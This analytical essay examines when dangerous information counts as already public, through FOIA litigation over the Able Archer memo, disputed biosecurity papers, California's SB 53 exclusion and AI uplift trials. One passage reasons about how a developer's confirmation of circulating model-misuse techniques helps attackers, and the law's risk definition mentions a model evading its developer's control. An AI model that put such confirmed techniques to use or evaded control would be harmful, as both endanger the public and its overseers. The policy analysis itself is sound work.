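In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83, an annual exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Parts of the Soviet military seem to have feared a real attack. On 5 November Leonard Perroots, then an intelligence chief with the US Air Force in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Perroots (1989) describes this in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a memo he wrote in January as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency. He wanted the intelligence services to learn from the episode.

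The National Security Archive, a private research institute, first asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the memo, but the agency said it had lost its copy. State Department historians found another copy in CIA files. In February 2021 they published a transcription, with small deletions, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's official documentary history. The department's Office of the Historian mentioned the Able Archer documents in its press release for the volume.

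Six months later the Archive asked the CIA for the original, which might show who had received the memo. The CIA released the cover letter but blacked out the whole text, including a first paragraph marked as unclassified (National Security Archive, 2022). The CIA said that some unclassified passages can still reveal sensitive sources and methods.

The Archive conceded that the exemptions could have covered the memo if nobody had published it. The lawsuit was therefore almost entirely about the effect of publication, and the Archive had good evidence that the CIA had taken part:

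- By law, the State Department must submit such documents to the agency they came from for declassification review.
- The CIA has staff who coordinate these reviews.
- The review of this volume took four years, and its preface thanked CIA staff for "arranging full access to CIA records".

In *National Security Archive v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2022), the CIA answered with classified statements that only the judge could read. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded from them that the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure". The third condition had failed, so he did not consider the other two. He apologised for his "admittedly cryptic analysis". "Properly" could mean that the State Department skipped a step or that someone at the CIA approved the text without authority, but he did not explain the word in his ruling.

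The Archive had also argued that the CIA should at least explain why it was withholding words that everyone could read. Boasberg replied that the CIA had explained this to him in the classified statements. He left open whether an unofficial disclosure could ever defeat an exemption.

The appeals court was less cautious. In *National Security Archive v. CIA*, Judge Childs (2024) refused to recognise any exception for public information separate from official acknowledgment. The copies in court records and on the Wayback Machine did not help the Archive, because further disclosure could still carry risks. Nor did the thanks in the preface or the duty to seek review, because both concerned the State Department's actions, and one agency cannot waive another's exemptions.

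If the rule is meant to avoid removing doubt, there was little doubt left to remove here. Readers already had the text in an official history, and the CIA's cover letter confirmed that the memo was real. Releasing the rest would mainly have confirmed that the historians had copied it correctly. The classified statements may contain a much better reason for withholding it, but nobody outside the government can judge that reason.

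The State Department took the entire volume off its website in 2022 and restored it in January 2025 without fifteen pages on Able Archer, including the memo. Nate Jones, who had pursued the memo for the Archive, reported this in the *Washington Post*. According to *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, a spokesperson told Jones that the department had removed the pages because of his lawsuit. The National Security Archive (2025) objected that the appeals court had said nothing about removing published pages and that some of the pages were unrelated to the case. It put copies on its own site. Someone who had never heard of the memo could now learn from a national newspaper that officials had deleted it and where to read it.

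### Whether the rule protects secrets or agencies

The obvious objection is that the rule protects agencies more than it protects secrets. The Archive says that Perroots had criticised the CIA's conclusions about the danger in 1983, so the agency had a reason to dislike the memo that was unrelated to protecting sources. An agency can also avoid official acknowledgment by never confirming anything. If a requester challenges it, judges presume that its sworn statements are made in good faith and give "substantial weight" to its view of the harm from disclosure. In the Perroots case, the Archive could not see the statements it had to answer.

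Courts are less strict when an exemption protects something other than national security. The Reporters Committee describes a case in which US customs officials sent trademark owners notices about seized goods. The owners were free to pass the notices on, so the government could no longer withhold them as confidential business information. The Commerce Department's definition of "published" also depends on whether recipients can share the information.

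In another case, prosecutors had shown a video of a prisoner's murder at a public trial. The appeals court decided that the privacy exemption could still serve its purpose, because only the people in the courtroom had seen the video and the victim's family still had some privacy to lose. A similar approach in the Perroots case would have required the CIA to show what withholding the text could still protect. Boasberg thought the agency had shown this, but Childs's rule does not require it.

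The best reply to the objection is that a refusal to comment protects secrets only if the agency uses it consistently. If the CIA denied false rumours and kept quiet about true ones, its silence would confirm the true ones. It has to refuse to comment in both cases, even though this will sometimes look absurd. And if the agency had to confirm every leak, a single disloyal employee could make it vouch for what he had leaked.

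Judges do set some limits. The Justice Department's *Connell v. CIA* (2024), a summary of a later ruling, describes an earlier lawsuit over drone strikes. The president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had made official statements that revealed the strikes. The court held that, after those statements, it "strains credulity" for the CIA to claim it did not even have an intelligence interest in the subject. Official statements that make an agency's justification implausible can therefore defeat a Glomar response, even if they do not exactly match the secret.

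Whether other kinds of evidence should count is less clear. The case before Judges Garcia and Ginsburg (2024) and a colleague involved a Senate committee report that referred to the CIA's "operational control" over fourteen detainees transferred in September 2006. *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), the ACLU of the District of Columbia's petition to the Supreme Court, argues that appeals courts disagree on this question. One lets judges weigh any relevant evidence that the records exist, while the other considers only the agency's own acknowledgment.

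The reply is convincing for rumours, where doubt still protects someone, but much weaker when another department has printed the document in full, because the CIA's silence then preserves hardly any doubt.

### When a laboratory confirms a technique

Confirmation is information in AI research too. Suppose people on public forums describe forty ways to make a model help with a certain kind of cyberattack. Only two work, and each of the forty takes a day to test. Someone who tries them in random order will need about fourteen days on average to find one that works (41 ÷ 3 ≈ 13.7). If the model's developer publishes a report confirming that a particular one works, that person will need one day, even if the report describes the technique in no more detail than the forums did.

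This differs from an attention hazard, which affects people who had overlooked the technique, because confirmation also helps people who know all forty but not which to believe.

A developer's confirmation of leaked techniques helps more when the techniques are harder to test. If each takes a minute to test, confirmation saves only minutes. If each requires weeks of extra training or expensive laboratory work, confirmation could save someone months and perhaps persuade them to start at all. A developer that can study its own model closely is also more believable than an anonymous post, just as a CIA director reading from dispatches is more believable than a reporter.

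The first two conditions of the legal test are useful here. Saying "Some of the methods in circulation still work" is much less specific than naming a working method, and a reader learns from it only that searching is worthwhile. *Wolf* also distinguished between the existence of records and their contents. A laboratory can similarly confirm that a weakness exists while withholding the method that exploits it.

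A laboratory that publicly dismisses thirty-eight of forty claimed techniques as useless identifies the two that work. To avoid this, it would have to stop commenting on all such claims, including false ones. But other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, need to know which claims to take seriously. The laboratory could tell them privately.

The third condition doesn't apply well here because it depends on which agency made the statement. If a government AI institute tests a company's model and reports that a technique works, readers will believe the report whether or not the company confirms it. An evaluator deciding whether to repeat the finding should consider whether the institute was in a position to know.

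The doctrine determines what a federal agency must release on request, not whether a private researcher should withhold a result. The CIA won the Perroots case and could withhold its copy, but the rulings did not stop the Archive from posting the State Department's text. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from the lack of official acknowledgment that repeating a leaked technique would be wrong, or from a developer's confirmation that it would be harmless.

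## Biology papers and the argument that the facts were already available

Journal editors decide whether to publish most dangerous biology papers, and they have no legal definition of "public" to apply. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the editors of major life sciences journals agreed in a joint statement that some information is too risky to print, though they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". There were still no agreed guidelines for deciding when to change or reject a paper, according to the US National Academies' report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Editors and authors therefore argue case by case, often about what was already available.

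### A paper about the milk supply

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper and gave reporters an advance copy. The journal planned to publish it on 25 May (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*, Nature News).

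Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services, wrote to the academy to object to the paper. He called it a "road map for terrorists", according to Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes his letter, in which he complained of precise information about the toxin and weak points in the supply chain. The journal delayed publication for about a month while its representatives met government officials. The academy's council then decided to publish the paper as originally accepted.

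The academy's president defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). He argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about the minimum amount of toxin, and that anything else in it that mattered to a terrorist was already "immediately available to anyone who has access to information from the World Wide Web". Fox News reprinted that sentence in *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*.

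Alberts's version of the "already public" argument is better than most because he considered what a terrorist would gain from the paper. But without the paper, a terrorist with web access would still have had to think of milk as a target, look up how the industry handles it, and work out which facts mattered. Readers of the paper did not have to do this work. The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all* reported that the paper pinpointed highly vulnerable areas of the dairy industry. Judge Warren had worried about the same kind of selection of facts in the hydrogen bomb article.

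Alberts also argued that publication would do good. He wrote that there was "everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments", because they could help the federal government get every dairy to use safer pasteurisation. The business school where Wein taught quoted this passage in its account of the dispute (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

His two arguments partly conflict. If the important facts were all on the web, officials could have found them there too, so it is less obvious why they needed the paper. The best way to reconcile the arguments is to distinguish the facts used in the model from the estimates it produced. Officials deciding which precautions to fund need to know how many lives each would save, but a terrorist has much less use for those estimates. The paper could therefore have helped defenders more than attackers, even though both had access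 to the same facts.

The argument from availability does not address the attention hazard. Someone who had never thought of attacking the milk supply could now read about it in the national news, and the department's objection probably drew more coverage.

The department did not change its mind. A spokesman told HealthDay that if the consequences were dire, the department, not the academy, would have to deal with them. That is a fair point about incentives, although the department would not have had to deal with the harm from suppressing useful research either. Later events don't show who was right. The National Academies counted only one serious biosecurity incident in the United States up to 2017, the anthrax letters, so the absence of an attack on milk is weak evidence that publication was safe.

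### Two influenza manuscripts

Alberts suggested that a new government committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, use the milk paper as a case study. The board, which advises federal agencies on research that others could misuse, reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Nobody tracks how many papers journals reject or change for security reasons, so the small number could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors miss them.

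Two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which the board reviewed in 2011, were the most controversial of the six. The virus had killed more than half of the people with laboratory-confirmed infections, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each found genetic changes that allowed it to spread between mammals through the air.

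Some of what Fouchier reported was arguably already available. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019), the mutations in his virus had all been found in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain. The new finding was their combined effect. Fouchier had also presented the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board made its recommendation. An earlier National Academies report had warned that by the time an author submits a manuscript, colleagues and conference audiences may already know much of what it contains.

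In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. It feared that the full papers would help "some person, organization or government" develop similar viruses for harmful purposes.

The board met again in late March 2012 to consider revised versions, and this time it recommended publishing both. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, which the board wanted him to clarify further. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research. New evidence also suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of natural outbreaks, and the board stressed that preparing for pandemics depends on countries sharing information freely. Officials had also struggled to find a practical way to give the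 withheld details only to people who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board judged how useful the papers would be to different readers. Its stated reasons for changing its mind did not include a finding that the information was already public. Judging usefulness seems the right approach, but much the same group of experts reached opposite conclusions with it within four months. Some of the change reflects new information, such as Fouchier's explanation that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. But the six votes against his paper show that experts with the same information could still disagree.

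### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government raised a separate objection to Fouchier's paper. European Union rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the EU, and Dutch officials decided that the rules covered his manuscript because *Science* is an American journal. Fouchier applied under protest in April 2012 and received a licence the same month. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to argue that he had never needed one.

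It relied on two exemptions. One covers information "in the public domain", which the EU rules define as technology made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. The EU definition is close to the US Commerce Department's definition of "published", but has no provision for manuscripts being submitted to a journal. The other exemption covers basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical goal.

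In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read both exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons. The judges accepted that Fouchier had used published methods, but they thought his choices in combining them had produced something new that was not yet in the public domain. They also decided that the experiments had the practical aim of finding out how the virus could become transmissible through the air, so the work was not basic research.

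The ruling on public domain is hard to fault as a reading of the text. Fouchier was sending the paper to a leading journal because it contained a new result. An author can't easily claim that a finding is new when submitting it to a journal and already public when dealing with an export office. Evaluators face the same difficulty if they announce a capability result as the first of its kind and then defend publishing it by saying that everyone already knew it.

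The ruling on basic research is more awkward. Supporters of the influenza work defended it largely by its practical value for spotting dangerous strains in the wild, but the more practical a project's benefits are, the harder it is to describe as basic research. Emphasizing those benefits could therefore strengthen the case for publication while weakening the case for the exemption.

Erasmus appealed, and in July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the ruling aside without deciding whether the exemptions applied. It held that Erasmus had no legal interest in challenging the licence requirement, because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it. The case therefore produced no binding decision on whether a new combination of published methods is in the public domain. Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider export control an inappropriate tool for the biological sciences.

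### Why open work can make the next finding more dangerous

Lewis and colleagues think it is a mistake to sort biological information into an open, safe category and a secret, dangerous one. Much of it can be used for both good and harm, and it often builds incrementally on earlier work that anyone can read. How dangerous a finding is also depends on who might use it. The same information could be hazardous if a hostile government had it but useless to a lone terrorist without a laboratory.

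They offer several rules of thumb for judging the hazard. The first, a version of marginal risk, is that very risky information should add a significant capacity to cause harm "over what is already widely available". "Widely available" is a stricter standard than public accessibility, and a thesis that a diligent chemist could track down in a foreign library would probably not meet it.

Another rule is that when a harmful project requires several pieces of information, a single piece is less hazardous if many of the others are still unknown. The pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. If a project requires ten pieces and two are public, a paper that supplies a third leaves seven to find, whereas if nine are already public, a paper that supplies the tenth makes all the required information available.

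If Lewis and colleagues are right, the fact that nearly everything in a paper is already public can be a reason to be more careful with the part that isn't, even though it is usually given as a reason to publish. In a capability report, the unpublished part might be the elicitation setup.

Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) raised the same problem. One gave the example of a published study that explains how to get from A to B and a new study that explains how to get from B to C. A reviewer who looks only at the new study may see nothing wrong with it, so the reviewer should consider whether getting from A to C is dangerous. Some participants also worried that AI systems could find and combine obscure, scattered information.

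These are expert judgments and are not based on measurements. The rule about missing pieces is also hard to apply, because a reviewer must know which pieces a harmful project would need and which are already public. Few editors know this about weapons, and a list of the missing pieces would itself be an information hazard.

Lewis and colleagues describe two other cases that show how claims about availability can mislead in either direction. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could modify smallpox in the same way. Another group at the same institution said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. If specialists could have predicted the result, they learned little from the paper beyond confirmation that the prediction was right. But the paper also reached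 many people who would never have made the prediction.

In 2013 researchers in California withheld the genetic sequence of what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This was cautious, but it limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Withholding the sequence probably made this harder to discover.

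### Prior availability in a disclosure framework

The most detailed recent procedure for such decisions comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) designed it for their own centre's work, which includes AI and biology, and describe it in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. Research teams fill in a short form when they propose a project and a longer one after it starts, then repeat both before publication. Managers review the answers and can call in a panel of experts, but the centre makes the final decision.

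The first question on the short form is whether the project is likely to reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one, or amplify an existing one. A report that only repeats open material can still need a review, because repetition may amplify a hazard. The longer form covers in more detail the information's novelty and accessibility, who might misuse it, how likely misuse is, and how bad the consequences could be. Prior availability counts in this assessment but does not exempt a project from review, whereas under the export rules it can.

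The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into a risk group. Each group has a recommended response:

- **Low risk:** no action.
- **Intermediate risk:** publish the results without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive data.
- **High risk:** share the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical risk:** do not do the research.

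A hypothetical project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group. Scoring projects this way is more flexible than a legal test, which usually has to classify a document as public or not.

Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can put a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance in the same band. They therefore treat it as one view of the risk and recommend closer analysis of unlikely but severe events. Strong evidence that likely misusers already have the information might reduce a risk a hundredfold without changing its score.

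Reviewers may also disagree about the scores. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told the 2025 workshop about a report his company had written with Microsoft on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. Reviewers' opinions on what to publish varied widely and tended to reflect their own tolerance for risk. Diggans said that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. Another company, EvolutionaryScale, asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, which may be why they agreed fairly easily. But that focus could also lead reviewers to overlook what future tools will make possible.

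Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme to show that open publication can be dangerous. In 2001 the group's deputy leader drew on articles in leading scientific journals, and his followers put together a crude laboratory. The example shows that people who want to do harm read open literature. It also shows that having the articles was not enough, because the programme never produced the large-scale attack its leaders wanted. Lewis and colleagues add that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start the programme. If so, the public warnings may have mattered as much as the technical papers, which were already available.

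Current US government policy gives authors little help with these decisions. The National Academies describe the 2024 policy on dual-use research as "now rescinded", and Atanda and colleagues list an executive order of 5 May 2025 as the policy that followed it. The order restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) and directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

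### A screen of 52,000 preprints

People who say that dangerous biology is already public rarely count how much of it there is. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to do so for bioRxiv, a website where biologists post preprints, manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for words from US and international lists of dangerous agents and techniques, and found matches in 2,361, or 4.5 per cent.

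The team then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, which scored each one from 0 to 5 on seventeen criteria. Nine covered established categories of worrying research, such as work that makes a pathogen more virulent. Three concerned pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five concerned sensitive technical detail. The model scored every abstract three times, and the team flagged those that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

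| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected | 52,713 |
| Matched a keyword | 2,361 |
| Scored by the model | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |
| Flagged for established categories of concern | 114 |
| Flagged for pandemic potential | 142 |
| Flagged for sensitive technical detail | 53 |

The last three rows overlap because some preprints were flagged in more than one group. The 23 per cent flagged share applies only to preprints that had matched a keyword. If that share held for all 2,361 matches, about 550 would be flagged, or roughly 1 per cent of the original collection. This estimate leaves out any worrying preprints that the keywords missed.

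A flag also doesn't mean that an abstract contains anything a misuser could apply. One of the pandemic criteria covers any research "involving a pathogen" that could plausibly spread widely among people, so an abstract can score highly just because of the virus it is about. One flagged paper studied how a bat coronavirus might spread to humans, which Sharma and colleagues call a legitimate public health goal.

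There are also reasons to doubt the scores. When the team ran a second language model on the screened preprints, the average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. Their agreement did not reach the level usually required for reliable conclusions on any of the seventeen criteria, and on nine it fell short of the lower level accepted for exploratory work. Some criteria have different names in different parts of the paper, which makes it harder to tell which were more reliable. The comparison groups are more reassuring, since 500 random bioRxiv preprints without the keywords and 500 papers from another preprint site both scored close to zero. But no human experts checked the results on a large scale.

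Sharma and colleagues describe a chain in which preprints contain technical detail, language models explain it to people with little training, and commercial laboratory services help those people act on it. Their study examines only the first step. They state that it "does not measure operational capability", the potential for later misuse, or the practical barriers that stop most people from applying what they read.

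The study supports the claim that probably hundreds of publicly available abstracts touch on dangerous subjects. It does not show that the methods behind them are available, because the team never opened the full papers. An evaluator therefore could not use it to argue that a particular protocol in a model's transcript was already public. She would have to find the protocol in the open literature and check that it was complete and correct.

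Sharma and colleagues would keep preprint sites open, but they suggest that authors declare sensitive content when they post a paper. They also suggest that journals could keep abstracts open and give detailed methods only to researchers whose identity they have checked. Such limits would work best for new papers, since readers may already have copies of old ones.

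## California's exclusion for publicly accessible information

California has given developers of the largest AI models a partial legal definition of "public", which journal editors lack. Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires these developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks excludes dangerous information that people can already get in much the same form without AI.

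A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). The bill sets no safety standard of its own.

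### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

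- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from a model's answer whose content is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a ...". A foundation model is any model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so the term covers small models as well as frontier ones.

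Several duties depend on this definition. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

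If a dangerous answer falls under the exclusion, a developer can leave it out of all this work. The developer decides largely alone whether the exclusion applies, because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill. An outside evaluator has no reporting duty under the act and can't use the exclusion as permission to publish anything.

### What developers may redact

A developer can redact the documents it publishes under the act when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for them allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

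The redaction rule does not mention whether the information is already public. A developer could decide that a textbook procedure creates no catastrophic risk and still redact it, because a report that singled it out would draw attention to it. The developer might find it hard to prove that the redaction was "necessary", but may not need to. The act requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can usually omit a transcript without redacting anything.

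Three business groups told the committee that not requiring disclosure of sensitive information would be better than making developers justify redactions. Their concern is reasonable, since even a short description of a redaction can hint at what was removed. But without any description, readers could not tell whether a redaction protects the public or hides a weak test.

### Reading the exclusion

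The act defines twelve terms, but not "publicly accessible", "substantially similar form" or "source". Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the three definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers, but not the others.

The bill's history only slightly clarifies what the exclusion covers. Legislators added the exclusion in a late amendment, and the committee's analysis paraphrases it in one line. *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, repeats that line without explaining it. Readers therefore have to infer the exclusion's scope from its wording, its purpose and other areas of law.

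A paper behind a journal's paywall probably qualifies, because anyone can pay for it and the exclusion sets no limit on price. American patent courts have accepted much more expensive documents as public, although their decisions would not bind a court interpreting SB 53.

An unlisted web page is harder to classify. Anyone with the address can open it, so it is literally "accessible". But a model might give the page's contents to thousands of people who would never have found it, and under the literal reading this would add no risk. The committee's analysis quotes advice to focus on marginal risk, which suggests that a page so hard to find should not count as publicly accessible.

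A leaked file probably qualifies as publicly accessible once someone posts it on an open website that people can find, because the exclusion does not require the source to be lawful or official. In freedom-of-information cases about national security, by contrast, a leak usually does not make information public. A file that circulates only in a private chat group would not be publicly accessible on any ordinary reading.

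The exclusion probably does not cover an answer that combines facts scattered across public sources. The strongest evidence is the phrase "substantially similar form", because twenty papers that each contain one fact do not have the same form as a correct set of instructions that combines them. The exclusion also refers to "a source" in the singular, but this is weak evidence because courts often read the singular in a statute as including the plural. The committee contrasted a search engine, which directs someone to information about dangerous pathogens, with a frontier model, which can "synthesize that information and guide a user". It was explaining the whole definition, not the exclusion, but it would be strange to treat synthesis as the new danger and then exclude every answer synthesised from public facts.

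The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply when a model breaks into a network by itself, even if a manual describes every technique it used. The exclusion therefore matters mainly for help with weapons. It is less clear how it applies when a model writes attack code for a person to run, since code is both information and a tool.

Because the information must be publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, developers can't use one another's models as the baseline. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answer, the answer can still create a catastrophic risk under the act. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem that Williams and colleagues described. The disadvantage is that a developer may have to assess and report a risk that its own release barely changes, because the same help is already available from a free model.

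### Whether publishing an answer makes it public

Suppose a developer's testers get dangerous instructions from its new model, and nothing similar exists elsewhere. The developer then posts the transcript on its website. Whether the exclusion now applies depends on the meaning of "source".

If a source is the place where a reader gets the information, a web page counts as a source other than a foundation model, so information posted there falls under the exclusion. A developer could then remove a risk from the legal definition by spreading the dangerous information. The US Commerce Department's rule on published technology is similarly circular, but its circularity at least serves the aim of leaving publication free.

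If "source" means where the information originated, the transcript does not count. This reading seems better because the word "otherwise" suggests that the information must be available independently of the model's output. Requiring a non-AI source would also have little point if anyone could create one by copying and pasting.

However, the origin of information is not always easy to trace. A chemist might read the transcript, test the instructions and write a paper in her own words. She would surely be a human source, even though the model gave her the idea. Some people also publish AI-written text without saying so. A developer could avoid some of these problems by accepting only sources older than the first model able to give the answer, but would then have to ignore genuine human research published since.

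### New York and Illinois

New York has adopted the same exclusion. Its legislature had passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor compromised by replacing much of the text and keeping several of New York's own provisions. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website uses California's wording for the exclusion, as does the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's account, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

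Another law firm, Davis Polk, summarises the exclusion as covering output that is "otherwise publicly accessible" and omits the rest. A developer that relied on this summary would exclude far too much. It could ignore a complete set of instructions because the separate facts were online, or because a rival's chatbot gave the same answer.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), which may be able to clarify the exclusion's terms, depending on how far its authority extends.

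The Illinois General Assembly has passed a similar law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Digital Policy Alert, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act has its own definition of "catastrophic risk". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes its obligations as closely aligned with those of California and New York. Its exclusion may still differ from California's, so developers should compare the wording before applying a judgement made under California's law.

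Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties. If an audit covers how a developer decided that certain answers were already public, the auditor would have reason to check those decisions every year.

### Testing for similarity

A developer could test whether an answer is "substantially similar" by having experts find the best public source, then rate it and the model's answer without knowing which was which. They could judge whether each was correct, complete, in a usable order and specific enough to follow. This test stays close to the wording of the exclusion, but experts may not notice what would confuse a beginner.

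Alternatively, researchers can compare people who have AI help with people who don't, as uplift studies do. If the group without AI help can use the internet but sees no AI summaries in its search results, its resources roughly match the exclusion's baseline.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All 153 had little or no laboratory experience. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The control group's devices and network blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

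Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

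After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided to also combine the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing that result, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

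AI may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result does support the more modest conclusion that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to complete this work in eight weeks. The range from the combined analysis also makes an average effect much larger than 2.6 times unlikely.

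The result also doesn't show that the models' answers were substantially similar to public sources. The models could have given much better explanations than anything online, and participants might still have failed because their hands were unsteady or their samples were contaminated. The exclusion is meant to ignore answers that add little risk, and an uplift trial tests for that, but the exclusion's wording compares the form of information, which the trial doesn't test.

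### Different tasks and newer models

Another study from the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

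The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer technology does not explain the difference. The tasks are a more likely explanation, because a person answering a written question can use a model's answer directly, whereas someone growing cells also has to carry it out. The evidence also has weaknesses, since most participants did only one task and a few found questions from two of the tests posted in full online. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work.

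Trials with newer models could produce different results. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues say that newer specialised biology systems make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at working with models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Software that connects models to automated laboratory equipment could reduce the need for manual skill. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

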